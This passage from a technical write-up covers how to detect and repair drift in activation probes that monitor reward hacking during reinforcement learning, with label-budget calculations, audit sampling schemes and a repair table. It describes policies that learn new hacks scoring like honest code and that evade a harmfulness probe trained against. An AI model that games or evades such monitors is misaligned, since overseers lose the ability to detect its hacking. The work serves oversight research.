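Platt scaling fits a slope as well as an intercept, so it can also repair scores that have become too extreme or not extreme enough. Shire and Kim traced most of their threshold failures to shifted and stretched scores, but did not test whether Platt scaling would have corrected the probes' probabilities.

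Neither repair improves the ranking unless it has reversed, which is unusual. After 400 updates with gradients flowing through the probe, the original probe of Fel and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.30 on Mistral, so harmful answers mostly scored below safe ones. A negative slope would reverse the ranking and raise the AUROC to 0.70, but newly fitted linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87.

When hacks of a new kind score like honest code, a new intercept raises the scores of both. This corrects the average probability, but the probe still can't tell them apart. The team has to refit the probe, and the labels it needs depend on the cause. If only the weights have changed, the old labelled transcripts are enough. In the forbidden-file experiment, refitting on replays restored balanced accuracy to 0.97 or 0.98. If the policy has found a new hack, the team needs labelled examples of that hack.

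*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2026) suggests how many labels are needed to train a whole probe. Its probes judge whether an answer to a science question meets a criterion, with about 15 labelled judgements per question. The macro-F1 score, which averages performance over both verdicts, was 0.767 with 50 training questions, 0.805 with 100 and 0.834 with 1,000. So training on about 1,500 labels came within 0.03 of the score from about 15,000. If hacks are rare, a random sample of 1,500 rollouts would contain few of them, so a team would have to search for hacks deliberately.

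Refitting can also fail. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained on preferences from a text classifier. After training, older probes that had played no part in it had an AUROC of 0.866 on the new model, while retrained probes had 0.770. The experiment used a single seed, so the difference could be noise. Toxic responses had also become rarer, so the retrained probes may have had few positive examples. After supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, retrained probes reached 0.957 to 0.973.

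Refitting a linear probe may fail even when the activations still contain the information. In an image classifier, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed the linear difference between land and water backgrounds at one layer. A refitted linear probe had an AUROC of 0.59 at that layer, but a nonlinear one stayed above 0.98. They found little sign of this in the language model trained against a harmfulness probe, where nonlinear probes improved on refitted linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04.

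A refitted probe also needs recalibrating, because its intercept reflects the base rate of the data used to fit it. The audit rollouts used to set the new intercept must be separate from those used to fit the probe, or the probe will look more accurate than it is.

### How many labels does an intercept need?

The standard error of the new intercept is approximately

1 / √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)),

where pᵢ is the corrected probability for rollout i. For n labels and a base rate of ρ, this can't be smaller than 1/√(n ρ(1 − ρ)), which is the value for a probe that gives every rollout the same score. A good probe has a larger standard error, because it is nearly certain about most rollouts and their labels say little about the intercept. The table uses the bell-curve scores from the running example.

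| Audit sample | Hacks expected | Lowest possible error of intercept | Error with bell-curve scores | Error of slope in Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 labels, 20% hacks | 40 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 200 labels, 1% hacks | 2 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 2,000 labels, 1% hacks | 20 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

These errors are in log-odds. With an error of 0.71, the 95% interval for the true probability of a rollout with a corrected score of 0.5 is 20% to 80%. With an error of 0.22, it is about 39% to 61%.

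When hacks are rare, the lowest possible error is close to one divided by the square root of the number of hacks found. A team should therefore base its labeling budget on how many hacks it needs to find. Lowering this minimum error to 0.2 takes about 25 hacks, or 2,500 random labels at a 1% hack rate. The formula is unreliable when the sample contains only two hacks, and at the same 1% rate, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none.

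Platt scaling fits a slope as well as an intercept, which adds little error when hacks are common. At a 20% hack rate, fitting the slope raises the intercept's error only from 0.36 to 0.37. With 2,000 labels and a 1% hack rate, the error rises from 0.31 to 0.43, because few labelled rollouts have scores high enough to help estimate the slope. When the audit sample is small and hacks are rare, a team may do better to estimate the slope from replayed transcripts and use the new labels only for the intercept. This assumes that the slope changed only because the weights did.

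Labels from a language model are much cheaper than labels from people. Xie and colleagues paid about $2.43 to label 500 responses on 3,766 criteria, or half a cent per response. But in 1,000 rollouts with only 10 real hacks, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of honest rollouts would report about 50 false hacks. Fitting the intercept on those labels would make the probe greatly overestimate the probability of hacking.

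### Which rollouts to label

When the probe is working, nearly all rollouts are obviously honest, so labeling a random sample wastes most of the labels. The team can instead label a larger share of the high-scoring rollouts and weight each label by one divided by that rollout's chance of being selected.

Suppose the probe flags 700 rollouts in a batch of 10,000 and leaves 9,300 unflagged, as in the case with an extra reward of 2τ for hacks and a penalty of 3τ for flags. The team labels 100 rollouts from each group, so each flagged label stands for 7 rollouts and each unflagged label for 93. It would typically find 97 hacks in the flagged sample and 16 in the unflagged sample. The estimated total is 97 × 7 + 16 × 93 = 2,167 hacks, or 21.7%, close to the true rate of 21.9%.

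If the team had labelled only flagged rollouts, it would have found that 97% were hacks, up from 82% before training. The probe would have seemed to improve while missing about 1,500 hacks. Labelling more flagged rollouts could not correct this, because every missed hack was unflagged.

Sampling flagged rollouts more heavily saves many labels while the probe still works. If hacking has fallen to 1% through a pure label shift, labeling 200 random rollouts gives an estimate of the hack rate with a standard error of 0.70 percentage points. Taking about 80 of the 200 from flagged rollouts reduces the error to 0.37 points, and a purely random sample would need more than 700 labels to match that. If the probe has started missing hacks, the weighted estimate is still unbiased, but it can be noisier than one from a purely random sample.

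Fitting an intercept or slope doesn't always require the weights. Choosing rollouts by score doesn't change the chance of a hack at any given score, so an unweighted fit works if the correction has the right form, and it is usually less noisy. Weights are safer if the form may be wrong, and estimating the hack rate always requires them.

Checking the unflagged group takes many labels because the group is so large that even a low hack rate in it can account for most of the hacks. If 300 random unflagged rollouts include no hacks, the team can be 95% confident that hacks make up less than about 1% of the unflagged group. But if 1% of all rollouts are hacks, the probe could still be missing nearly all of them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 labeled rollouts, none of them hacks.

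A team should also spread its labels over prompts, since 16 responses to the same prompt tend to contain the same hack.

### How teams refresh probes today

Some teams refit the probe throughout training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* did this after every change to the model, reusing the original 750 harmful and 750 benign answers and rereading their activations with the current weights. The updated probes' direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. Harmful behaviour fell much further than with a frozen probe, but the procedure collects no labels on new behaviour.

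Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use fresh labels in *ActProbe*. Their detector predicts from a robot's planned movements whether the robot will fail at its task. During reinforcement learning, they retrain the detector at every update on a sliding window of recent episodes and 200 fixed ones. Fresh labels are practical here because each episode shows whether the robot succeeded. The fixed episodes presumably help the detector keep recognizing failures that the policy no longer produces.

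Another approach is to feed the policy's changing hidden states into the reward model, as *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) does with little extra computation. Xie and colleagues never recalibrate their probe, which reads a separate frozen model. The policy's score on its science rubrics, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 0.232 to 0.643. But changes in the text still affect such a probe. When Xie and colleagues tested a probe of the same design on responses from two other model families, its macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741.

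How often to refresh a probe depends on how fast the model changes. In their image experiments, Fel and colleagues penalised reliance on the background and periodically recalculated the direction that represented it. Recalculating every 50 steps was often enough, but longer gaps gave the model time to encode the background along a new direction. Their analysis suggests that this happens faster when the learning rate is higher and when the penalty holds back more of the improvement on the task. The right interval for a language model's probe could therefore be quite different.

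### Methods for steady change

Gradual self-training needs labels only at the start. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) apply a classifier to slightly changed data, refit it using its own predictions as labels, and repeat. On American school yearbook portraits spanning many decades, this reached 84% accuracy, versus 77% when they adapted the classifier directly to the most recent photographs.

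The guarantee for self-training requires that each class move only a little between steps, relative to the gap between the classes, and that the base rate stay fixed. Even then, the bound on the error at least doubles with each step, so after ten steps it is more than a thousand times its starting value. Reinforcement learning can break both conditions, since it changes the base rate and can make a new hack common within a few updates. If the probe scores that hack as honest, self-training reinforces the mistake. Replayed transcripts are a safer way to follow changes in the weights, because their labels are real.

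Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), needs a steady supply of labels. For each rollout it outputs a set of possible labels: "hack", "honest", both or neither. The aim is for the set to leave out the true label in only a chosen share α of cases. After each labelled rollout, the method adjusts its working error level:

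αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ, which makes the next sets larger. Over T labelled rollouts, the share of misses is guaranteed to be within

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

of α, even if an adversary chooses the data. With α = α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and 2,000 labels, that margin is about 1 percentage point.

The guarantee is unusually strong, but it covers only the average over all labelled rollouts. At a hack rate of 1%, the sets could miss every hack and still meet a 10% error target. A separate guarantee for hacks would require running the method on labelled hacks alone, which are scarce. The method also doesn't correct the probe's probabilities.

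A team can decide when to stop trusting the probe by using a sequential test, which can be checked after every label. An ordinary test assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so checking it that often produces too many false alarms. A sequential test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the probe is still calibrated. If the claim is true, no bet makes money on average, and the chance that the gambler's fortune ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore raise an alarm at $20, however often it has checked.

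In the running example, the claim being tested might be that at most 2.6% of unflagged rollouts are hacks. Each audited hack multiplies the fortune by about 6.3, and each honest rollout multiplies it by 0.86. These are the best bets if the true share has risen to 16%, in which case the alarm would go off after about 20 labels on average. A team that doesn't know the new share in advance would need somewhat more. If it audited five random unflagged rollouts at each training step, it would probably notice the change within about five steps. It could then pause and label a larger sample to measure the new intercept. The same kind of test can run on unlabelled scores, but it would detect only a change in their distribution.

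### Matching signs to repairs

No study appears to have compared these repairs on a probe during reinforcement learning, so the last column of the table shows which findings come from experiments with probes and which follow from theory.

| Sign | Likely shift | Repair | Evidence that the repair has failed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed scores are unchanged, and estimates of the hack rate agree across thresholds but have moved | Label shift | New intercept | Random audits find more hacks among unflagged rollouts than the corrected scores predict | Theory |
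| Estimates of the hack rate are negative or differ between thresholds | The policy is avoiding the probe | New intercept from an audit sample | Corrected scores are too high in some score ranges and too low in others | Theory |
| Replayed scores have moved or spread out, but their AUROC is unchanged | Changed weights | New intercept, or Platt scaling if the spread has changed | Corrected scores are wrong on current rollouts | Experiments for the drift, theory for the repair |
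| The AUROC on replayed transcripts has fallen | Changed weights have moved the classes away from the probe's direction | Refit on replayed transcripts, then recalibrate | The refitted probe ranks current rollouts poorly | Experiments for ranking, theory for calibration |
| Audits find many low-scoring hacks, but replays look normal | A new kind of hack | Label examples of it, refit and recalibrate | The next audit finds more low-scoring hacks | Experiments for the missed hacks, theory for the repair |
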